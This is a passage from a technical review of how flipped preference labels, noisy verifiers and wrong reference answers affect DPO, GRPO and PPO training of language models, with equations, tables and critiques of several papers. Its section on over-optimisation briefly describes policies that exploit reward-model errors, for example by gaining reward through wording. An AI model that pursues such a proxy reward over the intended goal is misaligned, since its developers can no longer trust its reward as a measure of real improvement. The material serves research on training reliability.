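Averaged over the flips, the rDPO loss equals the loss on the clean label. rDPO adapts Natarajan and colleagues' noisy-label correction for classifiers to preference data, and the correction also works for fitting reward models. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted parameters grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. This factor is 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4.

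An older method, cDPO, instead uses label smoothing, training on a mixture of the recorded label and its reverse with weights 1 − ε and ε. This compresses the gaps a second time. At ε = 0.2, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.57 under ordinary DPO and 0.34 under cDPO, while rDPO recovers the full gap given enough data. Any benefit from cDPO must therefore come from something other than correcting the gaps, such as less overfitting to individual wrong labels.

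rDPO requires the right value of ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that it is known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and the trainer sets it to 0.2. A true gap of 1 then fits as 1.44. For a true gap of 3, the correction asks for A to win 110% of the time, so no finite gap is large enough and the scores keep moving apart for as long as training continues.

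### When flips depend on the responses

Real annotation errors probably vary with length, style and difficulty, and such errors can change the order of responses. Suppose annotators pick the longer response without reading either one 30% of the time. The longer response then wins with probability

0.3 + 0.7 logistic(Δ)

where Δ is its true score minus the shorter one's. If the longer response is worse by 0.5, it still wins 56% of the comparisons, and the reward model gives it a lead of 0.26. Any longer response that is worse by less than 0.92 ends up ahead. In the example this habit changes 19% of the labels, fewer than uniform flips at ε = 0.2, which would have kept the order.

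Flipped labels can reorder responses even if every pair has a flip rate below one half. Suppose response A has a true score of 1, response B has a true score of 3, and annotators have compared each only with a baseline that scores 0. If they never err on A but flip 40% of the labels on B, perhaps because B is long and technical, A gets a score of 1 and B gets 0.37. Both still rank correctly above the baseline, but A now ranks above B.

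Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested errors of this kind in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They calculated a flip score for each pair from the lengths of its responses, the responses' probabilities under the model, and the gap between their implied rewards, then flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest scores. The next table shows how accurately a one-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked clean test pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset.

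| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

rDPO was ahead of ordinary DPO up to 30%, but at 40% it fell below it and below chance. The formula suggests why. An average flip rate of 40% here means that nearly all the labels on some pairs are wrong and nearly all the labels on the others are right. With ε set to 0.4, rDPO's loss on a wrongly labelled pair is three times the loss for the wrong order minus twice the loss for the right order. Minimising it pushes the scores apart in the wrong direction without limit. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was much smaller, with 64.0% for rDPO and 65.0% for DPO at the same flip rate.

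Xu, Ye and colleagues propose FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip probability for each preference pair and includes it in the fit. The test with simulated flips favoured FA-DPO because the flips followed the same kind of logistic model that it fits, although FA-DPO used only the length features. On the original labels, FA-DPO had the highest ranking accuracy of the six methods tested, but its responses won no more often than DPO's.

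The labels for a single pair also can't determine its flip rate. If 64% of labels favour A, the true reward gap could be 1 with a flip rate of 20%, or 0.57 with no flips. Only an assumption about how flips depend on features can separate the two, and such an assumption still can't distinguish annotators who are careless about length from annotators who really prefer long answers. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that existing denoising algorithms had difficulty detecting feature-dependent flips in work on simulated robots, which suggests that the problem is general.

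### The errors of a finished reward model

Random flips shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores and add some chance errors to its parameters. More labels reduce the chance errors but don't restore the gaps. Flips that depend on features of the responses also bias the model toward those features, and more labels from the same annotators only make it learn this bias more precisely.

Once developers stop training the reward model, all of these errors become fixed functions of the prompt and response, so the same response to the same prompt always gets the same error. The errors bias the gradient by their covariance with ∇log π. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 too much to responses that open with a summary, and half the responses in each group do so. Under Dr. GRPO, this adds 0.25 to their advantages and subtracts 0.25 from the others, regardless of group size. This is a reason to be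 cautious about methods like that of El Mansouri and colleagues, who convert reward-model scores to 0/1 rewards and correct the errors as if they were random flips.

Fixed errors distort comparisons most when a group contains different kinds of acceptable response. For example, an assistant may answer a request immediately or first ask a clarifying question. Suppose a group has four responses of each kind, all equally good, but the reward model scores direct answers 0.1 higher. Dr. GRPO gives the direct answers an advantage of +0.05 and the clarifying questions −0.05. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation of 0.05, which makes the advantages +1 and −1.

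Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, model a reward as an average for the strategy plus variation within it. In groups of N responses, the variance of the advantage is then

(variance between strategies + variance within strategies) × (1 − 1/N)

Larger groups don't remove the first term. Tong and colleagues remove it by adding an instruction, such as "clarify first," to each training prompt so that all responses in a group follow the same strategy. They drop the instruction after training. With Qwen3-8B and GRPO, the average score over ten benchmarks rose from 28.1 to 33.5, and the score on one set of airline customer-service tasks from 31.3 to 44.0.

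It is unclear how much of this gain comes from fairer comparisons. The full method also rewards variety in the policy's output, and the ordinary GRPO run had no strategy instructions. The average rose by 1.3 points with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and by 1.1 with PPO, which doesn't compare responses within a group. Grouping by strategy also removes the policy's direct signal about which strategy suits a given request.

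### Accurate rankings with small gaps

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards in a pair, so uniform flips could leave it unchanged while reducing the variance of the rewards, which limits how quickly training proceeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of eight doubles this minimum time.

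The experiment testing this idea used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and RLOO, with a strong reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. Five weaker reward models were trained on ArmoRM's preferences, with different shares of the pairs coming from the policy's own responses. A sixth, artificial model had perfect rankings but small gaps between rewards. The table shows two of the five trained models, the artificial model and the true reward on a common scale.

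| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect rankings, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the reward model with perfect rankings raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a weaker reward model worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models (the five trained ones and the artificial one), the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation doesn't generalise, because there were only six reward models and Razin and colleagues built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They also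 say that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models.

Small gaps would probably matter less under GRPO, which rescales them, along with any noise in the scores.

### Harmless and helpful errors

The harm from a wrong score also depends on how often the policy produces the response. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, each response's logit rises at the rate

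π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Two kinds of error usually do little harm. A wrong score barely changes the update if the policy almost never gives the response, because π(y) is tiny. A wrong score below the policy's average lowers the response's probability, which only matters if the response was one of the best.

Some reward errors speed up training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The logit of the mediocre response rises at a rate of 0.284 and that of the best one at 0.016, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its logit falls slightly, and only the best response's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that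 the time saved grows without limit as the best response's starting probability approaches zero. The effect weakens or disappears if the two responses are similar enough that raising the logit of one also raises the logit of the other.

By the same reasoning, training can stall when a bad but common response gets a middling score, even if the best response still scores highest. Uniform flips make this more likely. In the group of four above, they doubled the second-best response's advantage and reduced the best response's lead. Random annotation errors are therefore unlikely to help, because a helpful error has to lower the scores of common, mediocre responses specifically.

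Partial credit can cause the same problem without any annotation errors. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

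Shang and colleagues also used the theory to design a measure of reward-model quality. It works like ordinary accuracy but doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every response that should have lost scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the measure with the gain in true reward. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help, so errors on rare responses probably aren't the main reason accuracy predicts the gain poorly.

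### Over-optimisation

A reward model that works well at first can fail later, because training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. As training continued, the learned reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Stopping training after a few epochs became common.

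Later work used a similar set-up to study which reward models fail and when. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the weaker reward models that gave faster early progress also reached their limit sooner, and the true reward sometimes declined in long runs. With more accurate reward models, the policy usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. However, accuracy on other models' responses was a poor guide to how well a reward model would train the policy. Reward models that ranked those responses well but the policy's own responses badly trained it poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

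The best reward model also differed between policies. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much.

Over-optimisation also occurs in group-based training on reasoning tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with GRPO against a process reward model, which scores individual steps of a solution. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, so wording accounted for much of the improvement.

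## Predicting whether noise slows training, lowers its endpoint or reverses it

The factors J and Jσ/σ̃ describe one average update. A training run consists of hundreds or thousands of updates, and the policy's success probability changes along the way. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues follow that probability through a whole run. They conclude that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the same errors lower the final success probability. The results differ mainly because El Mansouri and colleagues assume a KL penalty.

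### A policy with two possible responses

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in only two ways, one right and one wrong, and gives the wrong one with probability w = 1 − p. A single parameter z controls this probability:

w = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Raising z raises the log-probability of the wrong response at the rate 1 − w and lowers that of the right response at the rate w. The average GRPO update weights each effect by how often the policy gives the response and by the response's average advantage:

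average update of z ∝ w(1 − w)A_wrong − (1 − w)w A_right = −w(1 − w)(A_right − A_wrong)

In a large group with random flips, the gap between the two average advantages is J/σ̃. A small change in z also changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Treating many small steps as continuous motion, with learning rate η, gives the equation that Rad and colleagues derive:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ̃) [w(1 − w)]²

Learning is slow when w is close to 0 or 1 because w(1 − w) appears twice. The policy seldom samples the rarer response, and a step in z hardly changes w.

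Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction in which w moves. It falls towards 0 from any starting point below 1 if J is positive, and rises towards 1 from any starting point above 0 if J is negative. At J = 0 the average change is zero, but finite groups still produce random steps whose size falls as 1/√G. Rad and colleagues compare these steps to genetic drift, in which gene frequencies in a small population change at random without selection. A policy that never gives the right response stays at w = 1 whatever the value of J, because the update has no right response to reinforce.

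The model also extends to prompts with several kinds of right and wrong response. The right kind that starts out most common gradually displaces the other right kinds, while the wrong kinds become more equally common as they disappear. Learning is slower when the wrong responses are spread over many kinds. With one right kind and ten equally common wrong kinds, w falls at 55% of the speed it would with a single wrong kind.

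Random flips multiply all of these movements by the same factor. If J is positive, the policy therefore passes through the same states as it would with accurate rewards, but at a different speed. If J is negative, the policy moves backward along that path, and the most common wrong response comes to dominate.

### How the mix of errors changes the timetable

Rad and colleagues say that a run with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a clean one. In their model, this rule is exact for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ̃, so the only effect of the noise is to multiply the update by J. Under GRPO, the speed relative to a clean run is Jσ/σ̃, which changes as the policy improves.

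The difference is largest near the end of training. With accurate rewards and few wrong responses left, σ shrinks in proportion to √w, and dividing by it enlarges the advantages. The equation becomes dw/dt ≈ −ηw^1.5, and its solution is

w ≈ 4 / (η²t²)

False negatives stop this, because they keep the rewards varied even when every response is correct. As w approaches 0, σ̃ approaches √(ρ−(1 − ρ−)) instead of zero. Then dw/dt is proportional to −w², and

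w ≈ √(ρ−(1 − ρ−)) / (ηJt)

Ten times as many steps reduce the remaining error about a hundredfold in the first case and only tenfold in the second. False positives alone don't change the 1/t² pattern, since there are hardly any wrong responses left for the verifier to reward.

The next table compares two verifiers with J = 0.7, one with only false positives (ρ+ = 0.3) and one with only false negatives (ρ− = 0.3). It gives the time the two-response equation predicts for each stage of learning, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate.

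| Success probability | Accurate rewards | False positives only | False negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| From 0.5 to 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| From 0.9 to 0.99 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 63.1 |

False positives slow training more than false negatives do while the success probability is below one half, and less once it is above. Training with either verifier takes the same total time to raise the success probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Dividing the clean times by J would give 7.6, 7.6 and 20.5 for the three stages, which is wrong for every stage and off by a factor of three for the last stage with false negatives.

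A fixed training budget can make slower learning look like a lower endpoint. If training stops when the run with accurate rewards reaches 90% success, the run with false positives ends at 62% and the one with false negatives at 77%. Under the equation, all three would eventually reach 100%.

### The endpoint under a KL penalty

El Mansouri and colleagues study a different procedure, in which each iteration fully solves the KL-penalised GRPO objective instead of taking one gradient step. Let p_ref be the starting model's success probability. If the current success probability is p, the next one is

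p_next = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) e^(−J/(βσ̃)))

where σ̃ depends on p. (The published formula also has a small constant that prevents division by zero.) In other words, the odds of success equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(J/(βσ̃)). With accurate rewards the exponent is 1/(βσ), which is always larger, so flips lower the result of every iteration from a given p.

Take β = 1, a starting success probability of 0.3, ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2. In the first noisy iteration, the average observed reward is 0.31 and σ̃ is 0.462, so the starting odds of 0.43 grow by a factor of e^1.51, or 4.5. The new odds are 1.95, which is a success probability of 0.66. Repeating the calculation gives:

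| Iteration | Accurate rewards | With flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.661 |
| 2 | 0.834 | 0.637 |
| 3 | 0.863 | 0.636 |
| 5 | 0.910 | 0.636 |
| 9 | 0.9995 | 0.636 |

With accurate rewards, σ shrinks as the policy improves, so the advantages grow until they outweigh the penalty. Flipped rewards keep σ̃ at 0.4 or more, which limits the advantages, and the policy settles where the penalty balances them.

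The two papers agree once the penalty enters the two-response equation. Write ℓ for the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), and ℓ_ref for its starting value. Ordinary gradient steps on the penalised objective then give

dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]² (J/σ̃ − β(ℓ − ℓ_ref))

With β = 0, this is Rad and colleagues' equation, and the success probability keeps rising towards 1 if J is positive. With β above 0, it stops rising when ℓ − ℓ_ref = J/(βσ̃), which is the resting point of the recursion. Rad and colleagues also analyse a KL penalty in a slightly different form, and find a resting point above the starting success probability if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and below it if J is negative.

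The size of the penalty decides whether this matters. For the same starting probability and flip rates, the recursion settles at these values:

| β | Accurate rewards | With flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 1 | nearly 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | nearly 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

At β = 0.1, the flips leave fewer than one wrong response in ten million. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with an even smaller β of 0.01, so their theorem can't explain why their noisy runs lost accuracy. A more likely cause is that the noise slowed learning and training lasted only ten passes over the data.

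Even a small penalty can matter for very hard prompts. Under Dr. GRPO, the odds of success at the resting point are the starting odds times e^(J/β). Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and β is 0.1. The policy would end up solving it 69% of the time with accurate rewards (J = 1), but only 10% of the time with J = 0.7. Groups of eight would rarely contain a correct response to such a problem, so the run might end long before the policy reached either rate.

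A small penalty also offers little protection when J is negative. With J = −0.1 and β = 0.01, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 22,000 under the same formula.

### Random flips in code generation

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They flipped the unit-test verdicts independently at fixed rates. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting and scored the model by the share of 594 validation problems it solved at the first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

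The last column of the table gives the two-response model's prediction of initial learning speed, relative to training with accurate rewards, if every problem had a success probability of 12.8%. The prediction uses the standard deviations of groups of eight because the large-group formula is inaccurate when rewards are this rare.

| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Score | Change | Change ÷ clean gain | Predicted starting speed |
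|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −1.58 | −0.08 |

When J is zero or more, the model ranks the settings correctly, and its relative speeds are within about 0.12 of the relative gains. The calculation is crude, since real problems differ in difficulty and the speed changes during a run, so some of this agreement may be luck.

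At equal J, false positives lower the score by 1.4 points more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues link this to the difference between the 1/t² and 1/t patterns, but that difference would favor the run with only false positives, which has the faster late stage. No run came close to that stage either. The timetable above explains the result better, because false positives slow training more than false negatives do when the policy fails most problems.

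The collapse at J = −0.1 has the predicted sign but is much faster than predicted. For a problem with a success probability of 12.8%, the large-group equation predicts that the fall to 0.16% takes about 1,900 times as long as the rise to 20.8% with accurate rewards. In the real runs, each change took 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a failing policy writes longer responses. The training code gives a reward of 0 to any response it cuts off, even one that was on its way to a correct answer, and these extra false negatives would lower J further. A language model can also lose the ability to write working code in many ways that a model with two responses doesn't capture.

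These experiments support the "rate" part of "rate, not fate" better than the claim that noise leaves final accuracy unchanged. They show that a positive J helps and a negative J harms, but every run stopped while accuracy was low, so Rad and colleagues leave open what the final accuracies would have been.

### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a much higher tolerance for noise in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, using four responses per question and no KL penalty. For a randomly chosen share of questions, they flipped the rewards of all four responses together. When they flipped rewards on 40% of questions, so that J was 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for accurate rewards. Training collapsed when they flipped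 rewards on 50% of questions.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips of individual responses to do little more than slow convergence. In code experiments by Plesner and colleagues, however, response-level noise did more harm than question-level noise. When a flip rewards four wrong responses together, comparing them within a group cancels their equal rewards. PPO lacks this protection because it compares each reward with a learned prediction, so it can make all four responses more likely.

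The plotted runs last 150 steps with a batch size of 128, so they cover at most about a third of the questions, once each. This made the noise easier to tolerate, because the policy had no opportunity to memorise a wrong reward and the errors could average out across questions.

The result is also hard to reconcile with J as a simple measure of learning speed. At J = 0.2 learning should be about five times slower, but Lv and colleagues report fast convergence. An optimiser that rescales gradients, as Adam does, could offset part of the slowdown. Much of the gain may also not have depended on correct rewards. In a separate run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before responses grew so long that they exceeded the length limit. If rewarding phrases can raise accuracy to 70%, a score of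 72% under heavy noise is weak evidence that the policy learned from the remaining correct rewards.

In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips but learned more slowly than the larger model. Llama-3.1-8B scored much lower than the Qwen models even with accurate rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when 30% of questions were flipped. J was 0.4 in that run, twice its value in the Qwen runs with 40% flips, so J alone could not have predicted which model would fail.

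The models' earlier training probably matters more to the collapse than a low success rate, which doesn't explain it alone. Qwen2.5-7B got through a stage when it was right 5% of the time and 40% of questions were flipped, which made about 93% of the rewarded responses wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares other Qwen and Llama models under noisy rewards and other kinds of weak supervision, and attributes the difference between them to mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. After further pretraining on mathematical text, Llama behaved more like Qwen in reinforcement learning.

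Lv and colleagues also replaced the flips with real errors from reward models for open-ended tasks. These models labelled each response on its own as helpful or unhelpful, with 85%, 75% or 65% accuracy. When GPT-4o compared the trained policies' responses, the policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4 points and the one trained with the 65% model by about 25. If the errors were random flips, 65% accuracy would correspond to J = 0.3, which is higher than in the successful mathematics run. But a reward model repeats its errors, and the 65% model's scores also had only about a third of the variance of the 85% model's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated errors from that of lower variance.

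### More responses per prompt

If noise only slows learning, more computation should make up for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO with independent flips. They varied both error rates from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points, sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt, and ran each of the 108 resulting settings once per model. More responses per prompt raised accuracy but did not close the gap between noisy and accurate rewards.

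The theory predicts this, since larger groups reduce scatter but don't restore the average update. Making up for slower learning requires more steps, but every run made only a single pass over the data. None of these experiments tested "rate, not fate" directly, which would require keeping the group size fixed and training the noisy policy for at least 1/J times as many steps.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off well before the end at every noise level. This plateau could mean that noise lowers the endpoint, but a noisy training reward measures progress poorly. If the verifier misjudges 40% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones, a five-point gain in accuracy raises the average observed reward by only one point. In an additional experiment with equal error rates, noisy runs took considerably more steps to approach their final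 accuracy, which is consistent with noise slowing learning.

The same experiment shows that extra responses can recover some accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with 30% flips and 64 responses per prompt than with accurate rewards and four responses. The smaller model did so even with 40% flips. Both needed sixteen times as many responses to beat a very small clean run, so adding responses is an inefficient substitute for a better verifier.

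Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but the evidence for this is thin. For the larger model, they fit this equation to the final accuracy:

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.034 log₂G + 0.565ρ+ + 0.577ρ− − 0.936(ρ+)² − 1.052(ρ−)² − 1.978ρ+ρ−

The coefficients for the two error rates are nearly the same, and the last three terms together are close to −(ρ+ + ρ−)². The fitted accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the sum ρ+ + ρ−, which equals 1 − J. At a rate of 30%, the fitted accuracy is less than one point lower with false negatives than with false positives.

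The equation also predicts that a rate of about 30% for either error would give accuracy around 8 points higher than accurate rewards would. This is probably an artefact of fitting a quadratic curve to accuracy that stays level at first and then drops steeply. The equation has no term combining G with the error rates, so it gives the same gap between noisy and accurate rewards at every group size and can't show whether more responses per group would narrow it.

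For the smaller model, the fitted equation gives the opposite ranking. At a rate of 30%, false positives lower its accuracy by about 6 points and false negatives by about 2. Its fitted accuracy with correct rewards is 40% to 53%, compared with 61% to 68% for the larger model. The reversal is consistent with the timetable, in which false positives are worse for policies that fail often and false negatives are worse for those that usually succeed, but it is only suggestive because each setting was run once.

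### Clipping, shared parameters and changing error rates

Clipping has almost no effect in the theory of Rad and colleagues, which assumes very small steps. In practice it can change the outcome as much as the noise does. In their 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, El Mansouri and colleagues compared four clipping settings at three noise levels. DAPO's limits let a token's probability rise slightly further than PPO's. The final accuracies on GSM8K were:

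| ρ+ | ρ− | No clipping | PPO's usual limits | DAPO's limits | Tight limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 51.3% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 47.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 43.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 41.8% | 48.5% | 47.8% | 34.4% |

The usual clipping limits raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points at each noise level, DAPO's limits did about as well, and the tight limits lowered it by up to 7. With the usual limits, the policy was more accurate at J = 0.5 than without clipping at J = 0.7. A loss of accuracy measured in one training set-up may therefore not apply to another with the same verifier.

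The two-response equation also treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one changes its responses to others. A problem the policy never solves has no effect in the equation, but in a real run, random false positives on that problem still produce updates, which can disturb skills the policy already has. The harm from these updates should grow with the number of unsolved problems in the batch and with the learning rate, neither of which affects J.

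Shared parameters may also explain why the results at J = 0 vary so much. Rad and colleagues saw almost no change in accuracy, Plesner and colleagues saw runs end far apart, and Lv and colleagues' Qwen run collapsed. The theory predicts no average movement in any of these cases. But random changes to a trained network are more likely to damage it than to improve it, and the reward does not correct the damage.

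Finally, J can change during a run. Rad and colleagues allow for this in their equation but kept the error rates fixed in their experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false-positive rate was 0.32 for weak models and 0.83 for strong ones. If its false-negative rate were 0.2 throughout, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03. Training against such a verifier would improve the policy until J reached zero and then stall, because any further improvement would make J negative, and training would then make the policy worse. The endpoint would be lower even without a KL penalty, and an estimate of J from the start of the run would not predict this.

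## Recognising errors that repeat

Random errors partly cancel over a run, but errors that repeat keep pushing the gradient in the same wrong direction. A wrong reference answer causes the same correct answer to be rejected every time the problem comes up, and a judge that consistently misses one kind of mistake accepts responses containing it whenever the policy produces them.

### Wrong reference answers

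On a prompt with a wrong reference answer, J is zero if the policy never gives that answer and negative if it sometimes does, even when the average J over the dataset is well above zero. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the wrong label inactive in the first case and active in the second. Training on an active label reinforces the mistake, while an inactive label only wastes the group.

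How active a wrong label is depends on how often the policy gives the same wrong answer. If the policy gives that answer 0.1% of the time, 0.8% of groups of eight contain a match. If it does so 1% of the time, 8% of groups do. Each match makes the next one more likely, so a nearly inactive label can become active during training.

Yang and colleagues compared inactive and active labels by training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive labels, they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they used a wrong answer from the policy's current responses, so the label could change each time a problem came up but always matched at least one response. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

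| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

Active wrong labels did more harm than inactive ones at every error rate, but in mathematics the difference was under two points at rates between 30% and 70%. It became large only at 90%, where the policy trained on active labels ended below its starting point. Inactive labels have much the same effect as missing data. With half the labels wrong and inactive, increasing the number of problems from 800 to 4,000 raised the mathematics average from 36.1 to 40.5.

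The policy can also learn the right answer to a problem whose label is wrong. With 50% active labels, the policy's most common answer became more accurate early in training on mislabelled and correctly labelled prompts alike, reaching about 60% on both. Later, the mislabelled prompts fell behind. Yang and colleagues attribute the early gains to shared parameters, since an update on a correctly labelled prompt also improves reasoning on the others. In their analysis, correct answers gain on wrong labels as long as the share of wrong labels is below

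γa / (γa + b)

Here a and b are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled prompts, and γ measures how much an update on a correctly labelled prompt helps on a mislabelled one. If a = b, the limit is 50% at γ = 1 and 33% at γ = 0.5. The analysis assumes that the starting policy is more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. That assumption fails when the policy usually gives the same wrong answer as the answer key, which is also when a wrong label does the most damage.

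### Training on verified wrong answers

Experiments on training with wrong labels need labels that are actually wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined a dataset that Shao and colleagues had used to argue that training on entirely wrong answers still improves reasoning. The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected. Of the first 20 that Zhu and Kang inspected, eight were correct.

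GPT-5 Pro then listed every correct answer to each problem in the whole set, a rule checker compared the supposedly wrong label with this list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that the rule checker still considered wrong. A manual review of 100 final judgments found no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3%. Of the "wrong" labels, 16.4% were right, either because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. Removing these problems left 12,769.

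Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems for three passes, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC. The policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

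Wrong labels did more damage when the policy had several attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a policy solves at least once in k attempts. Compared with the starting model, training on wrong labels raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k, by as much as 6.1 points. Training on correct labels raised pass@k at every k. The wrong labels apparently made the policy more consistent but removed some of the correct solutions it used to find occasionally.

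These labels were highly active because they came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained. The policy matched them easily, and its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Anyone choosing between the datasets by training reward alone would therefore have picked the one with incorrect labels.

Labels that the policy hardly ever matches can lower accuracy, though in theory they should be harmless. In a further test, Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random integers, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's. This was probably because a few responses still matched the labels. If each response had a one in 1,000 chance of matching, about one prompt in each batch of 64 would contain a match. That response would get a GRPO advantage of +3.87, and the batch would have no correctly labelled prompts to outweigh it. Averaged over the random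 labels, such updates favour giving an integer over any other kind of answer, and which integer gets the reward is random.

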